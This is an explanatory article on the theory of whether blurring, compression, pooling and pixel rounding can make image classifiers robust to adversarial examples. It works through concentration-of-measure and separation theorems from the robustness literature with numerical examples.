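# Why blurring and compression can theoretically improve adversarial robustness: the concentrated-distribution argument and its assumptions

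## What does the argument claim, and what do blurring and compression do to an image?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels it. Neural network classifiers are prone to this. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) show a photograph that a network labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, with probability 0.99. After a perturbation of magnitude 1/255, too faint for a viewer to notice, the network labelled it "rock crab" with probability 0.93.

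One old family of defences simplifies the image before classification, by blurring it, shrinking it, storing it as a JPEG or rounding its pixel values. In theory, this can help because simpler images fill a smaller part of the space of all possible images. A classifier may be able to keep these tightly packed classes further from its boundaries, so that a small change no longer moves an image across one. Only parts of this argument have been proved.

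### Images as points

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels stores three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 3,072 numbers describe it. If each number is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the image is a point in a cube with n = 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1. Photographs take up almost none of this cube, so a point picked at random looks like television static.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat a classifier as dividing the cube into separate regions, one for each label. Every point gets a label, even if it is an image of static, so the classifier has boundaries in parts of the cube that contain no photographs. An attacker can move an image into those parts.

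Researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Raising all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. Raising only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a size of 1 in both norms. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are √3072 ≈ 55 apart in ℓ2.

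The attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A budget of 1 in ℓ∞ lets the attacker turn any image into any other, whereas a budget of 1 in ℓ2 allows a change of only 0.018 per value if spread evenly.

Shafahi and colleagues define an image of class c as having an ε-adversarial example if the classifier assigns a label other than c to some point within distance ε of the image. This definition assumes that the changed image still belongs to class c. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) instead require the label to be wrong for the changed image itself, though they note that the two definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification.

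The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance to the nearest point with another label. Consider a toy classifier that labels an image "bright" if its values average more than 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If an image has average 0.52 and no value below 0.02, lowering every value by 0.02 changes its label to "dark". Its margin is 0.02 in ℓ∞ and 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.1 in ℓ2. Some papers, including *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026), instead use "margin" for the gap between the network's score for the true class and its highest score for any other class. This gap can shrink while the distance grows, if the scores also become less sensitive to the input.

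*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) defines a classifier's robust risk as the probability that, for an image x drawn at random from the distribution, the classifier gives some point within ε of x a label other than x's true label. Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 of 1,000 test images, and another 240 are labelled correctly but have a mislabelled point within ε. Its ordinary error is 6 per cent, and its robust risk, estimated on those images, is 30 per cent. A real attack may fail to find the mislabelled points for some of the 240, so the error rate measured under attack is only a lower bound on the 30 per cent.

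The last two ideas, volume and density, are the least intuitive. In high dimensions, a region can have a tiny volume and still be very wide. The whole cube has volume 1, while a smaller cube with sides of 0.9 has volume 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. Cutting the range of each value by a tenth therefore removes almost all of the volume, but two of the remaining points can still be about 50 apart.

The class density is the probability density of a class's images over the cube, and U_c is its peak, or largest value. U_c is 1, the smallest value possible, when the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. It is 2 when the class is spread evenly over half the cube, and about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ when the class is spread evenly over the smaller cube with sides of 0.9.

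A distribution is concentrated (some later papers say "localized") when almost all of its probability lies in a region of very small volume. Pal and colleagues formally require a region with probability at least 1 − δ and volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is a constant and n is the dimension. The cube with sides of 0.9 meets this definition with C = 1 and ε = 0.1, so a distribution can be concentrated even if its images look nothing alike.

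### What the simplifications do to pixel values

A simplification T is any fixed map that removes detail from an image before classification. The classifier f receives T(x) instead of x, so the two together form a new classifier, f(T(x)), with its own decision boundaries in the original pixel space. Compressing the network, by pruning or rounding its weights, is a separate technique that doesn't change the images.

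Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell curve and shrink with distance. A crude version with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the row 0.2, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 into 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. The effect of blur on a perturbation depends on the perturbation's shape. If an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03 along the row, the crude version cancels the pattern, and a true Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces it to about 1.4 per cent of its original size. If the attacker adds 0.03 to every value, blur does not reduce the change.

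Downsampling reduces the number of pixels. Average pooling, a common form, replaces each 2 × 2 block with its mean, so that 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become a single 0.4, and a 32 × 32 colour image of 3,072 numbers becomes a 16 × 16 image of 768. Any pattern that sums to zero within each block disappears. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) finds that, on 512 ImageNet photographs, the histogram of the remaining perturbation comes to resemble Gaussian noise as pooling is repeated. It attributes this to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. That explanation fits perturbations made without pooling in mind. An attacker who expects pooling can choose a change that is constant within each block, which pooling preserves.

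Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to a coarser scale. An ordinary image uses 8 bits per value, or 256 levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tried depths down to a single bit, and *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) uses 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels about 0.143 apart. At 3 bits, 0.45 and 0.48 both become 0.429, so rounding removes a perturbation of 0.03. But 0.49 becomes 0.429 while 0.52 becomes 0.571, so rounding increases the same perturbation to 0.143. If pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation of 0.03 moves about one value in five across a rounding threshold. Rounding can therefore enlarge a change, whereas blur and average pooling can only shrink it or leave it the same size.

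JPEG combines several of these operations. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite every block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to something close to a fine checkerboard. The transform itself loses no information, but the encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number, which does. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 becomes 2, which the decoder turns back into 32. With a step of 40, a coefficient of 14 becomes 0 and its pattern disappears from the block. The usual tables have larger steps for finer patterns, because people barely notice their loss, and a quality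 setting scales all the steps together. Some defences modify this process. For example, *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) drops the colour conversion and searches for a table that removes perturbations while keeping the features a classifier needs.

It is not obvious that blurring or compression can remove what an attacker exploits without also removing what the classifier needs. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that the directions in pixel space along which networks are easiest to attack are the same ones they rely on to classify. Removing those directions therefore lowers accuracy, and an image that the classifier gets wrong counts towards the robust risk even without an attack.

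### Removing a perturbation, and who is attacking

From 2016 on, researchers proposed these steps as defences, mostly for the simpler reason that they hoped to remove the perturbation. Dziugaite and colleagues pointed out that image datasets consist largely of JPEG files, that an adversarial perturbation probably pushes an image out of the set of JPEGs, and that compressing it again might bring it back. The concentration argument instead concerns how T changes the clean images and what classifier one could then build for them.

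*Feature Squeezing* comes closest to connecting the two. Xu and colleagues observe that input spaces are "often unnecessarily large", which gives an attacker more places to look for adversarial examples. Squeezing shrinks the space by merging many different inputs into one. They used it mainly to detect attacks, by comparing the network's output on the original image with its output on the squeezed one, and did not claim that it widens the margins between classes.

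How well any such defence appears to work depends on whether the attacker accounts for it. In slides for their conference talk, Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) distinguish an oblivious adversary from an adaptive one. An oblivious attacker, often called "static" in older papers, ignores the simplification, computes a perturbation against the bare classifier f, and then submits the perturbed image to f(T(x)). An adaptive attacker targets f(T(x)) directly, with full knowledge of both parts. Against blur, an oblivious attacker may waste most of the budget on alternating patterns that the blur cancels, while an adaptive attacker puts it into smooth ones. Robust risk, as defined above, takes the worst point within the budget, so only adaptive attacks come close to measuring it.

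Evans and colleagues study an attacker who changes the image after compression, when the compressor can no longer remove the changes. The attacker's budget therefore applies to T(x) rather than x, and a given ε may not mean the same thing for both, as the rounding example shows.

### The argument in four steps

The full case for blurring and compression runs as follows.

1. Simplification concentrates the data: after T, the images of each class fill a region of much smaller volume than before.
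2. Concentration lifts the theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable, because those theorems need classes that are spread out.
3. If the classes are also separated, so that each occupies a region of its own at a sufficient distance from the others, a robust classifier exists.
4. Training finds such a classifier, and it withstands real attacks.

Step 1 is a claim about photographs and a particular T, so geometry alone cannot show whether it is true. It also requires choosing the space in which to measure volume, because downsampling, unlike blur, changes the number of dimensions.

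Step 2 follows from a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which proves that at least a certain share of a class's images must be misclassified or open to attack. That minimum share depends on U_c, and a large enough peak pushes it below zero, where the theorem guarantees nothing. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result under the same condition that U_c stays bounded. For a fixed mean squared error per pixel, the probability that an image is vulnerable then approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Escaping the theorem only removes the proof that every classifier must fail, and finding one that succeeds is still an open task.

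Step 3 is meant to supply one, and the toy example shows how. Suppose every value in a dark image lies between 0 and 0.3, and every value in a bright image lies between 0.7 and 1. Both classes occupy a tiny volume, and any dark image is at least 0.4 × √3072 ≈ 22 away from any bright one in ℓ2. The average-brightness rule then has a margin of at least 11 on every image. Pal and colleagues call a distribution strongly concentrated when its classes occupy separate small regions, roughly as here, with a small allowance for overlap. Concentration alone would not help, because two classes packed into the same small region are hard to tell apart even without an attacker.

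Mathematics helps least with step 4. Pal and colleagues state that their results concern existence and provide no general method for constructing the classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proposes that adversarial examples may arise because computational limits keep a learner from finding a robust classifier, even if one exists. In addition, applying step 3 to simplified images yields a classifier robust to changes in those images, but the attacker usually changes the originals. Extending the guarantee to the originals requires knowing how much T can enlarge a small change.

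### Two meanings of "concentration"

The literature uses "concentration" for two properties with opposite implications for robustness. Concentration of measure, the older term, describes a space in which every set of moderate probability lies close to almost all points. Mahloujifar and colleagues take a set holding at least half the probability and ask how much of the rest lies within a short distance of it, which in a concentrated space is nearly all of it. Even if a classifier errs on only 1 per cent of inputs, almost every input in such a space lies close to one it misclassifies. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) notes that however a sphere, ball or cube is divided into a few parts of non-negligible size, most points lie close to a different part.

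The cube with points spread evenly over it behaves like this. About 98 per cent of the cube lies within an ℓ2 distance of roughly 0.6 from the half where values average at most 0.5, although opposite corners are 55 apart. This happens because the average of 3,072 independent values is almost always close to 0.5. The brightness rule has a typical margin of about 0.2 on images spread out in this way, compared with a margin of at least 11 on the separated dark and bright classes.

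In steps 1 to 3, a concentrated distribution is one that departs from that even spread. Pal and colleagues describe a class as concentrated when it puts a lot of probability where the uniform distribution puts very little. Such concentration favours robustness, and their theorem shows that robustness requires some of it.

Papers use "concentration" in different senses, so readers have to check which one is meant. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affects robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) report that datasets with "high concentration" are inevitably non-robust, but that high density within classes is associated with high robust accuracy. These findings are compatible because "concentration" there means concentration of measure, while "density" means how close together the samples of a class lie.

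## Why are adversarial examples unavoidable when images are spread out?

When a class of images is spread thinly over the cube of pixel values, almost every image in it lies close to a point that the classifier labels differently. This holds for every classifier, regardless of its architecture, training or decision boundaries. Shafahi and colleagues prove it first for points on a sphere, where the geometry is simplest, and then for the cube. Their proof uses only two numbers: the share of the space that the classifier assigns to the class, and the peak density of the class.

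### Expansion and the isoperimetric inequality

The ε-expansion of a set consists of the set itself and every point within distance ε of it. For the class "cat", the proof expands the set of all points that a classifier labels as anything but "cat". A cat image inside this set is misclassified, and one outside the set but within ε of it has an adversarial example. A cat image is safe only if it lies outside the expansion, so the proof depends on how small the expansion can be.

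Isoperimetric inequalities show which sets grow least when expanded. In the plane, a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible boundary, and a shorter boundary means slower growth. Expanding a square of area 1 by 0.01 in every direction adds about 0.040 to its area, while expanding a circle of area 1 by the same distance adds about 0.036. On the surface of a sphere, a half sphere grows least among sets that cover at least half the surface. For points drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows least, as an appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

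In high dimensions, even the sets that grow most slowly when expanded grow quickly. On an ordinary globe, expanding a hemisphere by 0.1 radians raises its share of the surface from 50 to about 55 per cent. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same expansion leaves less than one seven-millionth of the surface uncovered.

In *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, Ledoux traces such observations back to Émile Borel in 1914. Borel showed that as n grows, nearly all of an n-dimensional cube lies within any fixed multiple of √n of the flat surface that cuts it in half at right angles to its main diagonal. The much sharper inequalities behind the cube theorem apply to any set with half the volume, and the distance does not have to grow with n.

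### The proof on the sphere

Suppose the images are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface. Let c be a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. At most one label can cover more than half, so with ten labels at least nine classes qualify. Let V_c be the peak density of class c divided by the density of an even spread over the sphere, so that V_c = 1 when the class is evenly spread.

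1. The other labels together cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of their region is at least as large as that of a half sphere, which covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. The safe points are those that have label c and lie more than ε from any other label. They are exactly what the expansion leaves over, so they cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
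4. The probability that an image of class c falls in any region is at most V_c times the share of the surface that the region covers. The probability that it is safe is therefore at most V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

All other images of class c are misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance ε. With n = 3,072, V_c = 1 and ε = 0.05, these images make up at least 98.7 per cent of the class. This ε is small, since opposite points on the sphere are 3.14 apart.

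The proof uses the data only at step 4, where it allows for the worst case, in which the class reaches its peak density everywhere in the safe region. A real class may have most of its images outside that region, and then a larger share of them is vulnerable than the proof guarantees. The guarantee also counts misclassified images together with those that can be attacked, so it doesn't distinguish an accurate but fragile classifier from an inaccurate one.

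### From the sphere to the cube

In the cube, the slowest-growing shape, if there is one, depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by using the Gaussian result. They draw n independent numbers from a standard bell curve and replace each number z with Φ(z), the share of the curve that lies below z. Each Φ(z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so together they give a uniformly random point in the cube.

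This map shrinks the distance between any two points to at most about 0.4 times its original value, because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). A move of √(2π)·ε, or about 2.5ε, among the Gaussian points therefore becomes a move of at most ε in the cube. Of all sets with half of the Gaussian probability, a half-space grows the least when expanded, and expanding it by √(2π)·ε raises its probability to Φ(√(2π)·ε). So any set with at least half of the cube's volume covers at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube after an ε-expansion in ℓ2. For ε = 1, that is 99.4 per cent.

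The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. If the label of class c covers at most half of the cube, a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Shafahi and colleagues give the exponent as −2πε², which appears to be a slip. The tail of the bell curve beyond t shrinks like exp(−t²/2), and substituting t = √(2π)·ε gives an exponent of −πε². Another theorem in the same paper has −πε², and Dai and Gifford (2021) use a cube inequality with the same factor of √(2π) in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*.

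The printed formula also fails when the cube with n = 3,072 is split into a dark and a bright half at an average value of 0.5. Points in the bright half more than 1.5 from the dark half make up about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube, but the formula allows at most 7.7 × 10⁻⁸. The error makes the theorem look stronger than it is but does not affect the logic of the proof. For U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected formula gives a probability of at least 0.993, compared with 0.9997 for the printed one.

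The table shows the share of a class that the corrected formula guarantees to be misclassified or open to attack.

| Density peak U_c | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | none | 31% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | none | none | 72% | over 99.99% |
| 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | none | none | none | over 99.99% |

### What a high density peak changes

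The last row of the table shows the class spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9, for which U_c is about e³²⁴. The formula gives a negative number, and so no guarantee, until ε reaches about 10.1 (or 7.1 with the printed exponent). By ε = 10.2 it already guarantees 99.9 per cent. The guarantee starts at roughly ε = √(ln U_c / π), so ln U_c has to be a hundred times as large for it to start at an ε ten times as large.

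Classes may still be vulnerable when the theorem doesn't prove that they are. Suppose two classes each fill one half of the smaller cube, with no empty space between them. Both are highly concentrated, with peaks of about 7 × 10¹⁴⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing for either at ε = 1. But if we treat the smaller cube as the whole space and stretch it to sides of 1, the peaks fall to 2 and the budget rises to 1.11. The same theorem then guarantees that at least 99.4 per cent of one class is misclassified or open to attack.

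To be robust, a classifier also has to assign some of the empty space around a class to that class. In the earlier example, the class is spread over the smaller cube, with values between 0 and 0.9. If the classifier assigns the class every image whose values average at most 0.5, a typical image in the class averages about 0.45 and has an ℓ2 margin of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. If the classifier instead assigns the class only the smaller cube, raising one value slightly is enough to change the label, because a typical image has at least one value within about 0.0003 of 0.9.

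Dai and Gifford prove a general version of this. If a label's region covers at most half of the cube, then a fraction less than 2·exp(−c²/2) of that region lies more than c from its edge in ℓ2 distance, however small the region is. For c = 3.3, that fraction is less than 1 per cent. A class that evenly fills its label's region is therefore vulnerable at a budget of 3.3, no matter how high its density peak. A high peak makes robustness possible only if the classifier can leave a wide buffer around the images.

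Shafahi and colleagues informally treat U_c as a measure of image complexity, with lower peaks for more complex classes. In MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike, so the images cluster near simple surfaces and U_c is large. The colour photographs of CIFAR-10 vary more from pixel to pixel, which suggests a smaller U_c and less room for robustness. This comparison is only qualitative because, as they concede, nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, so a dataset's exact U_c is unknown.

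The peak density U_c is also a crude summary of a class. Suppose 1 per cent of a class consists of near-identical black frames and the other 99 per cent is spread evenly over the cube. The black frames alone make U_c so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the class as a whole. Yet the theorem still shows, when applied only to the other images, that at least 99.3 per cent of them are misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 1. Blurring that produced a few very dense clusters could likewise raise U_c without protecting most of the class.

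### Does a nearby label mean a mistake?

The theorem assumes that a slightly changed image keeps its true class. Dai and Gifford point out that such bounds apply to human judgement too. They imagine a person who labels images on a screen but does not label anything that looks like static. The labelled images then take up at most half of the space, so a small change can turn most of them into images the person would not label. Conversely, adding a faint line drawing of a parachute to a field of static makes it meaningful. In such cases it may be right for the label to change.

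This objection does not apply to the version by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which starts from the inputs the classifier actually misclassifies and expands that set in two stages. If the set is not too small, the first expansion must cover half of the space, since otherwise the uncovered half would itself expand into the set of mistakes. The second expansion then covers nearly all of the space.

Suppose images are spread evenly over the cube and a classifier errs on 1 per cent of them. By the cube inequality above, expanding the set of misclassified images by about 0.93 reaches half of all images, and expanding it by another 0.93 reaches 99 per cent. An ℓ2 change of about 1.9 can therefore turn almost any image into one that the classifier gets wrong, judged by the changed image's own true label. The result carries over to photographs only if their distribution shows the same concentration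 of measure. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Why the ℓ∞ guarantee is weak

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is never larger than the ℓ2 distance, so the cube formula also holds with ε measured in ℓ∞. However, realistic ℓ∞ budgets are tiny. A common choice is 8/255, or about 0.031, whereas a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey. For a class spread evenly over the cube and a label that covers half of it, the exact form of the inequality guarantees that at least 53 per cent of images are misclassified or vulnerable at a budget of 8/255. But 50 per cent are misclassified without any attack, because the label misses half of the class.

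A better proof could not strengthen the bound much, because the bound must hold for all classifiers, and Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets expand in ℓ∞ almost as slowly as it permits. One such set comes from a classifier that uses a single pixel value, giving one label when the value is at most 0.5 and another when it is higher. Expanding either half of the cube by 0.031 covers 53.1 per cent of the cube, which matches the bound to the first decimal place. The average-brightness rule is far less robust, because 0.031 is about six standard deviations of the average and an attacker can change the label of almost every image.

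The guarantee improves when there are many labels. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so at least one label covers at most a thousandth of the cube. If a class were spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, U_c would be 1,000. The exact form would then guarantee that about 23 per cent of the class's images have an adversarial example at ε = 0.031, even if the classifier made no ordinary errors. Real photographs are surely far more concentrated, so the guarantee disappears again for them.

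For attacks that change only some values, but by any amount, Shafahi and colleagues prove a bound of 1 − 2U_c·exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of values changed. With n = 3,072 and U_c = 1, changing 128 values is enough to cause misclassification for at least 99 per cent of a class. For the class on the smaller cube, the bound guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change at least 999 values, about a third of the image.

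### Images on a surface with no volume

Photographs may lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the cube, just as a sheet of paper is nearly two-dimensional in a three-dimensional room. Such a surface has no volume, so U_c is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee at any budget. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface. The noisy images have volume, and the theorem applies to them.

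The reply is sound, but the guarantee it gives is numerically weak. For an image of 1,536 independent, uniformly distributed values, each stored twice to give 3,072, noise of up to 8/255 per value lowers the peak density from infinity to about e⁴²⁵³. The guarantee then applies only at ℓ2 budgets of about 37 or more.

Yet the infinite peak, which comes entirely from the duplication, does almost nothing to protect these images. Any classifier for the doubled images is also a classifier for the 1,536 original values, where U_c is 1 and an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough for at least 99.3 per cent of a class. Storing every value twice multiplies that change by √2, to about 1.4.

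The same reasoning applies to less artificial surfaces. Mahloujifar and colleagues credit Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi with observing that vulnerability can carry over from a simple distribution to real data if a smooth process turns random numbers from that distribution into realistic images. A small change to the random numbers then makes only a small change to the image. The argument weakens the more the process stretches distances, and it may stretch them a lot.

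Shafahi and colleagues list two other ways a classifier might resist attack. First, it could answer "don't know" for most of the cube and reserve its ordinary labels for small regions. An attacker could then no longer easily change an image's label from "cat" to "dog", but could still change it to "don't know", which would make the classifier useless. Second, adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute. That would protect a system in practice until someone found a better search method.

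### The feature-squeezing remark

Shafahi and colleagues discuss blurring and compression in one short paragraph, headed "Feature squeezing". They suggest that measuring the data in fewer dimensions could increase robustness, for example through JPEG encoding, quantization (rounding values to fewer levels) or autoencoders (networks that reduce an image to a short code and rebuild it), provided that accuracy does not suffer and U_c is not "substantially increased". They call the condition on accuracy the stronger assumption, and offer neither a theorem nor an experiment to support the suggestion.

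The condition on U_c seems to be the wrong way round. A larger U_c weakens the theorem's guarantee of attack, so an increase would help the defence. The suggestion instead requires that U_c not fall much. For example, average pooling over 2 × 2 blocks reduces the ℓ2 size of any perturbation by at least half, so a budget of 1 on the original image becomes at most 0.5 on the pooled one. If U_c were 1 both before and after pooling, the guaranteed share would drop from 99.3 to 85 per cent. But if U_c starts high and falls when the image shrinks, the smaller budget may not weaken the guarantee. The two effects cancel exactly in the one case that Shafahi and colleagues work out, in which MNIST digits are enlarged by repeating each pixel.

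A more basic limit is that the theorem covers every classifier of the original images, including f(T(x)). If the attacker changes the original image, the bound depends on the density peak of the original images, which T cannot alter. For example, if a class of static images is spread evenly over the 3,072-dimensional cube, pooling leaves 768 averages that cluster around 0.5 and raises the density peak from 1 to about 10³²⁷. In the pooled space, the theorem guarantees nothing for budgets up to about 15. In the original space, it still guarantees that at least 99.3 per cent of the class is misclassified or open to attack at ε = 1, even with pooling.

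So step 2 of the argument for blurring holds only when the attacker changes T(x) directly. When the attacker changes the original image, simplification might still make a robust classifier easier to find, but it cannot create one where the theorem rules one out.

The effect of bit depth on robustness depends on whether the attacker alters the image before or after it is rounded. Dai and Gifford prove that, for 32 × 32 colour images with b bits per value, less than a fraction 2·exp(−c²/2) of the images in any label's region can withstand ℓ2 changes of size c + 2√3072/2ᵇ, if the region holds at most half of all images. The second term is about 0.4 at 8 bits and about 14 at 3 bits, so the theorem leaves much more room for robustness when images are coarser. But it requires the altered image to have the same bit depth, so at 3 bits any change to a value must be at least 0.143. An attacker who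 alters an 8-bit image before rounding has no such restriction and can push a value over a rounding threshold with a far smaller change.

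## When does concentration guarantee that a robust classifier exists?

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. The classes must also be far enough apart that an attacker cannot push images from two of them to the same point. Pal and colleagues prove that the data must be concentrated for a robust classifier to exist, and that one does exist when the data are concentrated on well-separated regions.

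### Why robustness requires concentration

Pal and colleagues place the images in a ball of radius 1 instead of a cube. They assume that every image lies at least 0.1 from the ball's surface and that the budget is at most 0.1, so no perturbation leaves the ball. Fitting the cube of 3,072 pixel values into the ball with this margin means dividing all distances by about 31, so a budget of 0.01 in the ball corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 0.3 in pixel values.

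A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if its robust risk at budget ε is at most δ. By the theorem, if such a classifier exists, then at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-concentrated, meaning that some set S has probability at least 1 − δ and volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

1. The robust risk is a weighted average of the risks of the individual classes. If the average is at most δ, at least one class k has a risk of at most δ.
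2. Let A be the region with label k. An image of class k is safe only if every point within ε of it also lies in A. The safe points form a smaller region, which is A with a layer of thickness ε removed. An image of class k falls in this smaller region with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any two sets E and F, let E + F contain every sum of a point in E and a point in F. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality states that Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n). The nth root turns volumes into lengths, since for a cube it gives the side. Now let E be the safe region and F a ball of radius ε. Their sum still lies inside A, so Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the unit ball.
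4. Since A lies inside B, Vol(B) is at least Vol(A). Substituting Vol(A) for Vol(B) gives Vol(E) ≤ (1 − ε)^n·Vol(A), which is at most e^(−nε)·Vol(A). The safe region is therefore the set S that the definition asks for.

Removing a layer of 0.01 from a disc of radius 1 leaves 98 per cent of its area. In n = 3,072 dimensions, removing the same layer leaves at most 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of a region's volume. The simpler bound e^(−nε) gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a classifier to protect 99 per cent of a class against changes of 0.01, that 99 per cent must therefore lie in less than a ten-trillionth of the volume of the label's region.

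If all K classes are equally common, the theorem applies to each of them, with Kδ in place of δ. For ten classes and a robust risk of 2 per cent, this means at least 80 per cent of every class lies in a tiny volume. At a robust risk of 10 per cent, Kδ reaches 1 and the bound on every class becomes trivial, although the theorem still applies to at least one class.

### How little the requirement rules out

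Even a limit of a ten-trillionth is easy to meet in high dimensions. The cube of pixel values, scaled to fit inside the ball, fills only about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁷ of the ball's volume. The theorem's limit is never below about 10⁻¹³³ of the label's region, because the budget is at most 0.1. A class of static spread evenly over the whole cube therefore counts as concentrated, unless the label's region is a tiny part of the ball. Yet the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues shows that almost all images in such a class can be attacked at a pixel budget of 1, if the label covers at most half of the cube. Concentration is therefore necessary for a robust classifier, but it is little evidence that one exists.

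The constant C also depends on the classifier, which weakens the requirement further. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95 per cent dogs and 5 per cent cats. A classifier that always predicts "dog" has a robust risk of 5 per cent at any perturbation budget, since its prediction never changes. Its "dog" region is the entire ball, and removing a layer of thickness ε leaves a ball of radius 1 − ε. The theorem then shows only that the dogs lie in this smaller ball, which Pal and colleagues had already assumed.

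### What separation adds

The converse of the theorem is false, because two highly concentrated classes can share the same small region. Strong concentration excludes this case. A distribution is (ε, δ, γ)-strongly concentrated if every class k has a region S_k such that

- an image of class k falls in S_k with probability at least 1 − δ, and
- an image of class k falls within 2ε of any other class's region with probability at most γ.

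Their second theorem states that an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier then exists. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's region. The remaining points can have any label.

Suppose an image x of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from every other region. An attacker moves it to a point x′ at most ε away. Then x′ is within ε of S_k but not of any other region, because otherwise x would be within 2ε of that region. The classifier therefore labels x′ as k, and the attack fails. This argument doesn't cover images outside S_k, which have probability at most δ, or images within 2ε of another region, which have probability at most γ. The robust risk is therefore at most δ + γ, which is 3 per cent when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.02.

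This proof uses only the probabilities and the distances, not the volume of the regions. In the ball setting, separation implies small volume, because the second theorem shows that a robust classifier exists and the first then shows that the data are concentrated. In the argument for blurring, packing each class into a smaller volume therefore helps with step 3 only if it also leaves the classes far enough apart.

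A better construction cannot, in general, replace the distance 2ε with ε, though Pal and colleagues suspect that it could. Suppose two equally common classes each sit in a tiny cluster, and the clusters are 1.5ε apart. Neither class comes within ε of the other, but the point halfway between them is about 0.75ε from both. Whatever label the classifier gives that point, the attacker can move every image of the other class there, so the robust risk is at least 50 per cent.

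### Applying the theorem to simplified images

Neither theorem is specifically about blurring or compression, but we can apply the second one to the simplified images T(x). To extend its guarantee to the original images, we need a limit on L, the largest factor by which T can stretch the distance between two images. A classifier that withstands changes of size ε in the simplified images withstands changes of at least ε/L in the originals. L is at most 1 for Gaussian blur and is ½ for average pooling over 2 × 2 blocks.

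However, in that case the original images were already separated. Let class k's region in the original space be the set of images that T maps into S_k. If two simplified regions are 2ε apart, the original regions are at least 2ε/L apart, because T increases distances by at most a factor of L. The second theorem therefore applies directly to the original images, with the same δ and γ. Blur and pooling may make such regions easier to find, but they cannot create the separation. Rounding has no finite L, because it can turn an arbitrarily small change into a full step, so separation after rounding does not guarantee any minimum distance between the original regions.

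### Two distributions that meet the condition

Pal and colleagues construct an example on a sphere of radius 1, with distance measured along the surface. Points in class 1 lie within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and their distances from P are uniformly distributed over that range. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 grows without limit near P, so the impossibility theorem for the sphere gives no guarantee for that class.

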